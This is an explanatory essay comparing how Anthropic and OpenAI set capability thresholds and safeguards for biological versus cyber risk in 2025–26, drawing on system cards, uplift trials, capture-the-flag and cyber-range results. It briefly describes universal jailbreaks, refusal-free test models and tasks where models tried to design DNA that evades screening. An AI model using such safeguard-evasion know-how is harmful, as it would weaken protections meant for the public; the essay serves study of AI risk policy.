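# Why AI developers treated cyber risk less cautiously than biological risk

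## How developers decide when a model needs stricter safeguards

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies. These policies list dangerous things a model might help people do, and the protections the company will add once a model can help with them. Most of the policies include biological weapons and cyberattacks.

In 2025 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, took more care over biology than over cyber. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic did not know whether the model needed them but could not rule it out. In July OpenAI applied stricter safeguards for biology when it launched ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company had no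 definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, the report that accompanied the launch. Both companies kept ordinary safeguards for cyber. Neither thought cyberattacks harmless, and neither had tests that could settle exactly how dangerous its models were, so the difference needs explaining. In February 2026 OpenAI applied stricter cyber safeguards to one model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the danger level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*.

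### From a named danger to a safeguard

Companies follow much the same procedure. METR, a non-profit that works on AI safety, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which a model must get stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such promises if-then commitments, meaning that the developer will apply certain protections if a model turns out to have a certain ability.

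A developer first names a danger, then works out who might use a model to cause it, how they would do it, and where they now get stuck. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions that a danger must meet for OpenAI to track it most closely. There must be a plausible way for a model's ability to lead to the harm, and a way to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that the same people could not have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021. And it must either happen at once or have no feasible remedy. OpenAI included cyber with biology among the dangers it tracks most closely, so it had accepted, at least in principle, that AI could make cyberattacks severe and could add something that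 older tools did not.

The developer then sets the threshold, which could be a limit on risk itself, such as a maximum probability of a mass-casualty attack. Most developers base the threshold on the model's abilities instead because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, abilities are easier to evaluate. But risk also depends on who has those abilities and how well the targets can defend themselves.

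Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model crosses the weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. OpenAI requires stricter safeguards before releasing a model it rates High in capability, and even during development for one it rates Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

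Both of these thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other available resources. In an uplift study, for example, one group of volunteers might plan a laboratory procedure with the model while another group uses only the internet, and the gap between their results is the uplift. The size of that gap depends on which other resources are used for comparison. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body to which both companies belong, defends fixed dates on the grounds that if the comparison moved forward each year, every new model might look like a small step beyond the last while the absolute danger kept growing. The brief also acknowledges that fixed dates may become outdated, and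 that no one has defined how much uplift is "significant".

OpenAI rates a model High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Its two examples are automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Both involve replacing human work, whereas the biological threshold concerns help given to a person. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the cyber threshold vague and highlights the word "automating". It makes a similar criticism of the biological threshold, which could mean that the model enables one novice in ten thousand or all of them. On a strict reading, a model that turned mediocre hackers into good ones without automating their work might stay below High in cyber, whereas comparable help to a novice would count in biology.

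Developers then test the model. For biology, they ask it laboratory questions and have outside experts probe it. For cyber, OpenAI uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a prepared program or machine to recover a hidden string, and cyber ranges, simulated networks on which it must carry out a multi-step attack. OpenAI tests versions of the model that almost never refuse, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals, and treats the scores as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the results rather than relying on a single score. It may conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research. Company leaders make the final decision. Developers publish the outcome in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its abilities,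 tests and safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent* is one such report.

Finally, the developer chooses safeguards. Anthropic's stricter tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), has one standard against misuse and one against theft of the model. For Claude Opus 4, the main protection against misuse was classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers and block those in a forbidden category. Much of the knowledge involved is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a description of a flaw in a web server can help an engineer repair it or an intruder exploit it. Anthropic therefore also offered vetted access, which exempted organizations it had checked from some of the blocking.

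OpenAI's written requirements for models rated High are at least as strict for cyber as for biology. OpenAI requires the same class of protections against misuse and theft in both fields, and for cyber it also requires precautions against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale internal use. Cyber was therefore less restricted at OpenAI in 2025 either because of how the threshold was worded or because OpenAI judged that its models had not reached it.

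These rules were in force in 2025. Anthropic has since rebuilt its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 2026, centers on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports.

### What to do with a doubtful result

These tests rarely give a clear yes or no, so the decision depends heavily on whether developers presume a model is safe or dangerous when the results are unclear.

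Under a rule-out standard, stricter safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic adopted this standard in its 2025 policy, promising to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show otherwise. It applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this basis. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it would apply the safeguards to models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold, because it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

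Under a rule-in standard, a developer applies stricter safeguards only once it has evidence that the model has reached the threshold. A developer using this standard for cyber risk might wait until a model had broken into a well-defended test network without help.

Precautionary activation means switching on the stricter safeguards without establishing that the model has reached the threshold. It can be temporary. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, which announced the Claude Opus 4 decision, allows the company to remove or adjust the safeguards if later testing puts the model below the threshold.

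OpenAI's framework contains no equivalent of Anthropic's promise. The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the available evidence, but OpenAI does not say how it should decide doubtful cases. OpenAI commits to start building safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, but that commitment does not require using them. Because the framework leaves doubtful cases open, OpenAI could treat doubt as enough reason for stricter safeguards in biology but not in cyber without breaking its own rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a system card for a coding model that preceded GPT-5.3-Codex, rates the model as very capable in cybersecurity but short of High, and adds that the company expects abilities to keep rising rapidly. This approach is closer to a rule-in standard than to a rule-out one.

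### Three forms of lighter treatment

Cyber could end up with lighter treatment than biology in three ways, which call for different defenses.

A developer's policy may set no threshold for a given danger, as was the case for cyber at Anthropic in 2025. The company listed cyber operations as an ability under "ongoing assessment" and required no safeguards for it. METR correctly counts cyber among the dangers that Anthropic's policy covers, but no cyber test result, however alarming, would by itself have triggered ASL-3. The developer then has to defend its policy, and the quality of its tests hardly matters.

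A developer may judge that a model has not reached a threshold in its policy. OpenAI reached this conclusion about the cyber capabilities of ChatGPT agent, which solved capture-the-flag challenges about as well as the company's earlier model o3. Disputes over such cases are about how well the tests measure a model's capabilities and whether to assume it is below the threshold when the evidence is unclear.

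A developer may accept that a model has reached a threshold, or may have, and still use weaker safeguards than it would for another danger. OpenAI's framework allows this in limited circumstances. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI could not have made this choice for cyber before February 2026, because until then it had not treated any model as High in that field.

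### A break-even rule

Stricter safeguards have a price even when they work. Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to add moderately to computing costs. Whether the price is worth paying is a matter of expected value, and a simple rule helps to keep the arguments apart. The rule is a home-made device; neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published anything of the sort. Safeguards are worth their cost when

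p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and L is the extra harm to expect if it has. The share of that harm that the safeguards prevent is r. C is the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate use that they block. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even chance:

p = C / (r × L)

Stricter safeguards are worth adding when the harm they are expected to prevent is greater than the burden they impose. For example, if the potential harm were a hundred times as large as the burden, and the safeguards would prevent half of that harm, they would be worth adding if the chance of the harm occurring were above 2 percent.

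The rule also explains the two standards of proof. When the break-even chance is tiny, a developer can hardly ever be sure enough to go without safeguards, so in practice it applies a rule-out standard. Waiting for positive evidence is defensible when the chance is high. A developer can therefore consistently hold two dangers to different standards, as long as their break-even chances really differ.

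The rule omits one of Anthropic's motives for acting early, which was to gain practice with the safeguards before it needed them. That benefit does not depend on p. Companies' policies also don't provide the numbers the rule requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every policy scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept.

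Still, the rule is good enough to show what each of the four main reasons for treating cyber differently would have to change:

- Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, so blocking them sacrifices more legitimate work. This raises C.
- A single cyberattack does limited harm compared with a pandemic. This lowers L.
- Attackers already have capable tools, so the model adds less to what they can do. This also lowers L, which counts only the extra harm.
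- Requests for attack and for defense look alike, so safeguards must either let more attackers through, which lowers r, or turn away more honest users, which raises C.

Each reason, if true, pushes the break-even chance up. None of them has any bearing on p.

The companies have therefore been accused of applying inconsistent standards of evidence. They adopted stricter safeguards for biology while still unsure whether their models had crossed a dangerous level. For cyber, OpenAI kept ordinary safeguards until it was no longer comfortable with the uncertainty, and Anthropic's policy would not have automatically required stricter ones even with proof that a model had crossed that level. If the chance that a model had crossed a dangerous level was similar in the two fields, only a higher break-even chance for cyber could justify the difference, and neither company's policy contains an estimate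 of one. Anthropic did give a reason that could support a higher break-even chance. It mentions defensive uses of cyber ability in its policy, and sees no clear reason to expect defenses against CBRN weapons to improve in step. OpenAI's stated reason in July 2025 concerned the chance that its new model had crossed a dangerous level. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High in biology and the new one had improved a little further, while OpenAI found that its cyber scores were about the same as o3's. That is a real difference in the evidence, but a flat score shows only that the chance had not risen since the previous model, not how high it already was.

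## Anthropic and Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards for biology, no threshold for cyber

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025. In that version, Anthropic set capability thresholds for helping people build CBRN weapons and for automating AI research. It set no threshold for cyber capabilities and promised only to keep assessing them.

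### Two entries in one policy

Anthropic said it set the CBRN threshold because a model that crossed it could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and because the company saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". A model that crossed the threshold needed both parts of ASL-3.

The threshold was not precise. In the main text, a model had to help people both get a weapon and deploy it to meet the threshold. In an appendix, Anthropic wrote "obtaining, producing, or deploying", which suggests that significant help with a single stage would be enough. The imagined attacker had funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialized expertise at the start. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of abilities that would call for stronger protections.

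For cyber, Anthropic worried about models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples were finding new chains of zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker), writing complex malware, and running large network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic accepted that these abilities could pose serious risks and might warrant ASL-3. But it was unsure what the right threshold and safeguards were, and thought stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar abilities. It promised to consult experts, consider giving different users different levels of access, and test models either before or after release, though a test after release could not inform the decision to release.

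Anthropic's expectations about defense explain the difference better than uncertainty about where to set a threshold, since it faced that uncertainty in both fields and still set a threshold for CBRN. However, it applied those expectations unevenly. It set the CBRN threshold because it had no clear reason to expect better defenses, but set none for cyber partly because better defenses were possible. Anthropic based these priorities on commissioned research, expert advice and internal discussions, but the policy contains no evidence that defenders would gain more from the models than attackers would.

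### How cyber lost its threshold

Anthropic had once treated the two dangers more alike. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) named CBRN and cyber threats together as examples of catastrophic misuse. It defined a catastrophe as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Any model that substantially raised the risk of such misuse needed ASL-3, whatever the field. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to let world-class experts try to extract dangerous help from it on both cybersecurity and extreme CBRN risks. But Anthropic was already developing tests for biological weapons, while it expected to develop cyber tests later, before the cyber danger became substantial.

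The 2023 version also treated better defenses differently, as a possible reason to remove safeguards already in place. Anthropic wrote that a model under ASL-3 might later return to ASL-2, the ordinary tier, if biological or cyber defenses advanced.

In March 2024 Anthropic set a numerical threshold for cyber capabilities. Its *Claude 3 Model Card* describes six classes of expert-level task, in which a model had to find an advanced flaw in a body of code or write a working exploit for one. A model would reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at least once in five attempts in at least two of the six classes, and if security researchers judged that its successful attempts showed an expert's intuition. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of that generation, scored 30 percent on one of the flaw-finding tasks, but only with substantial hints, and Anthropic's advisers judged that it had not reached the threshold.

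The biology test at the time worked similarly. Anthropic would call in experts if people below expert level answered questions relevant to biological weapons at least 25 percent more accurately with the model than with Google, or if the model improved by 25 percent over Claude 2.1 on one of two question sets. Both fields therefore had preset numbers and experts to interpret them. Anthropic could evidently write a cyber threshold, even if it later came to think this one was wrong.

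Anthropic dropped the cyber threshold in October 2024, in version 2.0 of the policy, and moved cyber to ongoing assessment, in the same words it would use in 2025. Version 2.0 also replaced preset warning tests, which had a safety margin, with the rule-out standard. This gave Anthropic a heavier burden of proof for the dangers that still had thresholds. Its changelog does not include the treatment of cyber among the most notable changes in version 2.0. In March 2025 the company added a higher CBRN threshold, for models that could help state weapons programs, but still set none for cyber.

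### The biology results

The evidence on Claude Opus 4 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which also covers Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. The threshold applied to all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but Anthropic ran its own tests only for biology. It relied on British and American government institutes for chemical risks, and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks.

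Anthropic's most direct test was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps. Anthropic reports an average score of 25 percent for the internet-only group, 42 percent for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for the group with Opus 4. The uplift was 2.53× for Opus 4, compared with 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 1.53× for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7.

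Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was only slightly below 2.8×. Anthropic reports a margin of error of 13 points either way for the average scores of the internet-only and Opus 4 groups. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 2.8×. The 5× threshold was of little use in this trial because, with the internet-only group at 25 percent, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic also set an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not define the term.

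There were also reasons to discount the result. Every participant made critical errors, and Anthropic considered a written plan a much weaker test than a real attempt, which takes materials, persistence and practical skill.

The virology tasks gave more cause for concern. In these tasks, the model itself designed the workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as ruling out the ASL-3 threshold and a score above 80 percent as evidence that the model had reached it. Scores in between required further testing. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task and 72 percent on the other.

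The score of 0.83 is above the level Anthropic had set for positive evidence. Anthropic wrote only that the scores increased its concern, and still described the model's status as undetermined. That is defensible, because one simulated task cannot establish that a novice could build and use a weapon. Also, most of the improvement over Sonnet 3.7 came from designing genetic sequences, which is only part of the work. Even so, the score is the strongest published sign that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

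Other results were more reassuring:

- **Weapons knowledge.** Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, against a bar of 27. Sonnet 3.7 had managed 18. Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.
- **Evading DNA screening.** Companies that make DNA to order check whether the sequences belong to dangerous organisms. The models had to design fragments that would pass these checks and still assemble into a virus. They sometimes managed one or the other, but no model managed both.
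- **Laboratory skills.** Opus 4 reached human level in three of four categories of a public test called LAB-Bench, and fell well short in the fourth, interpreting figures. The bar was human level in all four.

For a fourth test, made up of virology questions with images, Anthropic set the threshold at the expert average of 22.1 percent. Opus 4 exceeded it, but Sonnet 3.7 had already done so, and Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy to be informative.

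Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days trying to get the models to help with weapons. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain steps toward a biological weapon but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

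### Why Anthropic could not exclude the threshold

Anthropic could not clear Opus 4, even though the model fell below most of these bars. The policy required strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold after others had improved it with widely available methods, such as further training or better tools. Opus 4 was just below the limit in a small trial and above it on one virology task, so it could hardly meet these requirements.

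Anthropic was also unsure how to interpret its tests. It did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and it reports that some of the experts it surveyed thought others overstated the importance of such skill as a barrier. It also did not know how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world. It was confident only about the higher threshold, judging that Opus 4 was still far from giving substantial help to a state weapons program.

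Even in biology, however, Anthropic did not automatically require stricter safeguards when one test failed to rule out the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, and neither score ruled it out. Anthropic still released the model with ordinary safeguards, reasoning that it was below the 80 percent line and that its other results were clearly weaker than those of Opus 4. Anthropic made an overall judgment and had more doubt about Opus 4.

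Before it had the Opus 4 scores, Anthropic decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to put its next most advanced model under stricter protections, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. The Opus 4 results supported that plan, but somewhat lower scores might not have changed it. Anthropic had no cyber threshold that called for similar preparation.

### The cyber results

For its cyber tests, Anthropic borrowed the names "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" as informal labels for two levels of danger.

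At the informal ASL-3 level, a model could substantially help unskilled attackers or let elite ones run many more operations. In one scenario Anthropic described, attackers carry out more attacks of a known type that can cause an economic catastrophe, because a model either helps low-skilled groups hit poorly protected targets or lets experts attack many targets at once. In the other, unskilled attackers launch far more small attacks, adding to losses that Anthropic put at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. At the informal ASL-4 level, a model could let a poorly resourced state operate like one of the world's best hacking groups, most likely by finding new flaws and writing exploits at least as well as an expert.

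Most of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic gave the model standard hacking tools and reported whether it solved each challenge within 30 attempts. It rated challenges by difficulty. An expert would need less than about an hour and a half for an easy one, up to four hours for a medium one, and much longer for a hard one. These are the results that Anthropic published, with totals added:

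| Type of challenge | Opus 4, all | Easy | Medium | Hard | Sonnet 4, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 11 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 22 |
| Breaking into a remote server | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 8 |
| Networks of several machines | 2 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | none | 1 of 4 |
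| Total | 31 of 58 | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 | 25 of 58 |

Both models also solved 22 of the 39 challenges in Cybench, a public set whose results Anthropic had already counted in these categories. Opus 4 was good at easy challenges but solved only 8 of the 29 harder ones. Its lead over Sonnet 4 was modest, compared with a large lead in the biology trial.

Anthropic regarded the network challenges and a set of cyber ranges as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. It thought the network challenges resembled real networks closely enough that any success was significant. Opus 4 solved two of the four, and this was the first round of testing in which a Claude model had solved one without assistance. On the three cyber ranges, which had 25 to 50 machines each, Opus 4 used software that experts had designed to help a model organize an attack. Anthropic called the ranges its most realistic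 test of autonomous cyberattacks but published no scores, reporting only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three.

None of these tests had a published pass mark. Anthropic described the server challenges as effective for ruling out danger, because a model without those skills probably couldn't run an operation alone or help an expert much. Opus 4 solved five of the nine, and Anthropic did not explain what score would have been too high to rule out danger. There was also no human trial like the one in biology, even though the informal ASL-3 level partly concerned help for unskilled people. The American and British government institutes also tested the model's cyber abilities before release, but the card does not include their findings.

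Anthropic concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It attributed the higher scores to general progress in coding and in working on long tasks, and expected the scores to keep rising.

This conclusion is well supported for the informal ASL-4 level, since a model that fails 11 of 14 hard puzzles, with 30 attempts at each, is unlikely to match the world's best hackers. It is less convincing for many small attacks. Anthropic wrote that web applications offer the largest target for mass cybercrime, and that a model could be useful there even with moderate success rates, particularly to novices. Opus 4 solved every easy web challenge. That does not prove uplift, because attackers already have automated tools and Anthropic did not compare people with and without the model, but uplift remains possible. In biology, Anthropic adopted stricter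 safeguards because it could not rule out uplift.

### What the stricter safeguards covered

The two parts of ASL-3 differed in scope. One was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Anyone who stole them could run Opus 4 without Anthropic's protections and use it for anything, including cyberattacks. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, it required a second person to authorize access to the weights and began limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are very large files, such limits should eventually make them hard to copy out unnoticed.

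These controls made the model harder to steal for any purpose, so the precautions Anthropic took over biology also gave some protection against cyber misuse. The standard covered criminals, terrorists and other attackers without state-level resources, but not nation-states that targeted Anthropic specifically. In the revision of May 14, Anthropic had also widened the exemption for insiders, which had previously applied only to highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, to include all sophisticated insiders.

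The standard against misuse was much narrower in practice. According to an Anthropic footnote, the new classifiers at first screened "exclusively" for biological weapons, and the company was still considering whether to extend them to some other CBRN threats. Anthropic also wrote that its new measures against misuse did not aim to address anything unrelated to CBRN. Requests to Opus 4 for ransomware were covered by the ordinary ASL-2 protections, which included training the model to refuse and automated detection of misuse.

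The scope was this narrow because Anthropic expected a would-be bioterrorist to need help with many separate questions over a long period. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections, and did not try to block every isolated fact.

A simpler test shows the effect. Anthropic sent the models tens of thousands of plainly forbidden requests on subjects from biological weapons to cyberattacks and hate speech. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43 percent of them without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76 percent with them. The safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran the biology requests. The overall figure rose so little because few responses were harmful to begin with, and the classifiers did not block those in other fields. The test used single, blunt requests, so the percentages are a poor guide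 to what a patient attacker could obtain in biology or cyber.

### Cyber in the reports on Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5

In August 2025, three months after first activating ASL-3, Anthropic released an update, Claude Opus 4.1, again under ASL-3 as a precaution. It still did not claim that its models had crossed the CBRN threshold. Its policy required a full new round of tests only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested or if six months of improvements had accumulated. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), neither condition applied. Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests and included a summary of cyber results next to those for biology and autonomy, although cyber still had no formal threshold.

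The same was true of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026.

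## OpenAI, July 2025 to February 2026: biology rated High first, cyber later

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold throughout 2025 and tested its new models against it. It began treating models as High in biology in July 2025 and in cyber in February 2026. The same committee reviewed both fields under the same framework, so the published ratings show fairly directly why the High rating in cyber came seven months later.

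### Four thresholds and one definition of severe harm

OpenAI set these thresholds in April 2025:

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice meaningful help, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables the novice to create a known threat. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. |
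| Cyber | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. | The model finds zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and builds working exploits for them without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. |

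OpenAI defined severe harm in both fields as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify on financial damage alone. But OpenAI wrote that a Critical biological model could lead to millions of deaths, with few defenses available to society. For a Critical cyber model, it described a possible catastrophe from attacks on military or industrial systems but didn't estimate the size. At the High level, it expected more frequent biological terrorist attacks and more cyberattacks of existing kinds.

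A Critical rating has much heavier consequences than a High one, because OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the Critical cyber threshold extremely high, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company had concluded by September 2026 that its model Astra met that threshold. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported that August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

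### ChatGPT agent and the argument from small steps

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) justifies the biology rating by arguing that several recent gains, each of which might look minor, could together push models that were already close to High over the threshold.

A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can release a dangerous model without ever seeing a large jump. This reasoning guards against that mistake, but it doesn't identify which release crosses the threshold, and it works only if the developer has separate reasons to think its models are close to that point. OpenAI had some reasons, though its results were mixed.

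The agent did little better than earlier models on written tests. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, all of which scored above the human average of 40 percent. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but below 42 percent, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. On a third test, which covered practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, it beat the 63 percent that marked the top fifth of PhD experts but not the 80 percent that experts reached by consensus.

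Outside experts were more worried. The biosecurity organization SecureBio found the agent roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. SecureBio chose ten very hard literature-search questions that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions selected this way can't measure overall ability, but SecureBio judged that the agent's research skill gave it some new capabilities that would be especially useful to a malicious person.

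OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They saw large potential for uplift, mostly for graduate students and for researchers with laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the agent's errors could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

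OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerned novices, so these findings fall short of it, but OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It also protected against direct help to experts working with known biological agents, a danger the threshold did not cover.

### Why the agent stayed below High in cyber

OpenAI tested the agent on more than 100 public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges at high school, college and professional level. The company had recently replaced its old set of challenges with a much harder one, so it retested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for comparison. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the agent did slightly better than the older models at college level and slightly worse at high school and professional level.

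The cyber ranges were a harder test. One imitated the network of a small online retailer. The model had to move between several systems, exploit configuration mistakes and known web flaws, and steal sensitive data from cloud storage. Working alone, the models found two of the servers and then mostly got stuck. With a rough plan from OpenAI, they reliably found the login page and the credentials but could not work out how to run their own code on the server. They succeeded only when OpenAI gave them part of the solution code.

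The agent also failed, with or without hints, a much simpler two-machine range that OpenAI had designed as a minimum check. This is the best evidence for the cyber rating. A model that can't pass the minimum check is not close to automating attacks on well-defended companies, and it would have needed many small gains to get there.

OpenAI did treat the two fields differently in its use of web browsing. It reported the cyber results with browsing switched off, so that the agent couldn't look up published solutions, but it reported several biology results with browsing on, and SecureBio saw the improvement in search. Switching browsing off makes more sense for public puzzles than for the retailer network, which OpenAI had built itself and which contained known web flaws that any real attacker would look up. The published scores may understate what the agent could have done. Even so, the gap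 between the two fields in July 2025 was wide enough to make different ratings reasonable.

### November 2025: three skills, three tests

The cyber evidence changed quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 27 percent of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November, solved 76 percent. OpenAI still rated the newer model below High for cyber risk, and its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a new method for deciding whether a model is High.

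OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm by either of the routes in its High threshold. It found that every one of them had required three skills, and it matched each skill with a test:

- **Finding advanced, useful exploits.** OpenAI used professional-level CTFs and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts.
- **Carrying out a whole attack toward a goal.** OpenAI used its cyber ranges, with 16 attempts at each.
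- **Working consistently, so that an attacker can scale up or avoid discovery.** OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. The model had to find and exploit each flaw without seeing the application's source code, and OpenAI counted how often a single attempt succeeded.

OpenAI acknowledged the weaknesses of these tests. CTFs follow paths set in advance and leave out the deception, planning and adaptation of a real campaign. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges. The cyber ranges had no defenders watching for intruders and fewer distractions than a network in everyday use. OpenAI concluded that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

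This rule demanded more of a model than the written High threshold did. The threshold covers a model that can automate either whole attacks or the work of finding and exploiting flaws. Under the three-skill test, a model had to do well at all three skills (finding exploits, carrying out whole attacks and performing consistently). A model that was excellent at finding flaws but poor at moving through a network could meet the threshold and fail the test. OpenAI could argue that past severe attacks needed all three skills. But people supplied those skills in the past, and a criminal group could use a model for the skill it lacked and provide the others itself.

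OpenAI also derived the three skills from severe incidents, so the test is poorly suited to harm that builds up from many small ones. Yet OpenAI's stated concern at the framework's High level was a larger volume of existing attacks. By February 2026 OpenAI had made this narrower focus explicit by aiming its High safeguards at long, coordinated campaigns rather than at what it called conventional abuse, such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware.

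GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 80 percent on CVE-Bench and passed six of the eight cyber range scenarios that OpenAI scored, including the online retailer scenario, which no model had passed in July. It failed one of the other two, and OpenAI gave it partial credit on the last because it had exploited a configuration mistake.

OpenAI wrote that the CTF and CVE-Bench scores were strong but below its thresholds for "potentially High" capability. It did not give numbers for those thresholds in its explanation. On CVE-Bench, it argued that even occasional mistakes, if they formed a pattern, were incompatible with large-scale cyber operations.

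Results from Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, supported a lower rating. Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better than GPT-5, and perhaps slightly worse. The new model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Irregular judged that the new model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

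However, Irregular had not made full use of compaction, which lets a model keep working after it fills its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). OpenAI named compaction as a main cause of the improvement, and in its own tests it let the model use up to ten context windows. Irregular's results are therefore weak evidence that the model was no more dangerous than GPT-5.

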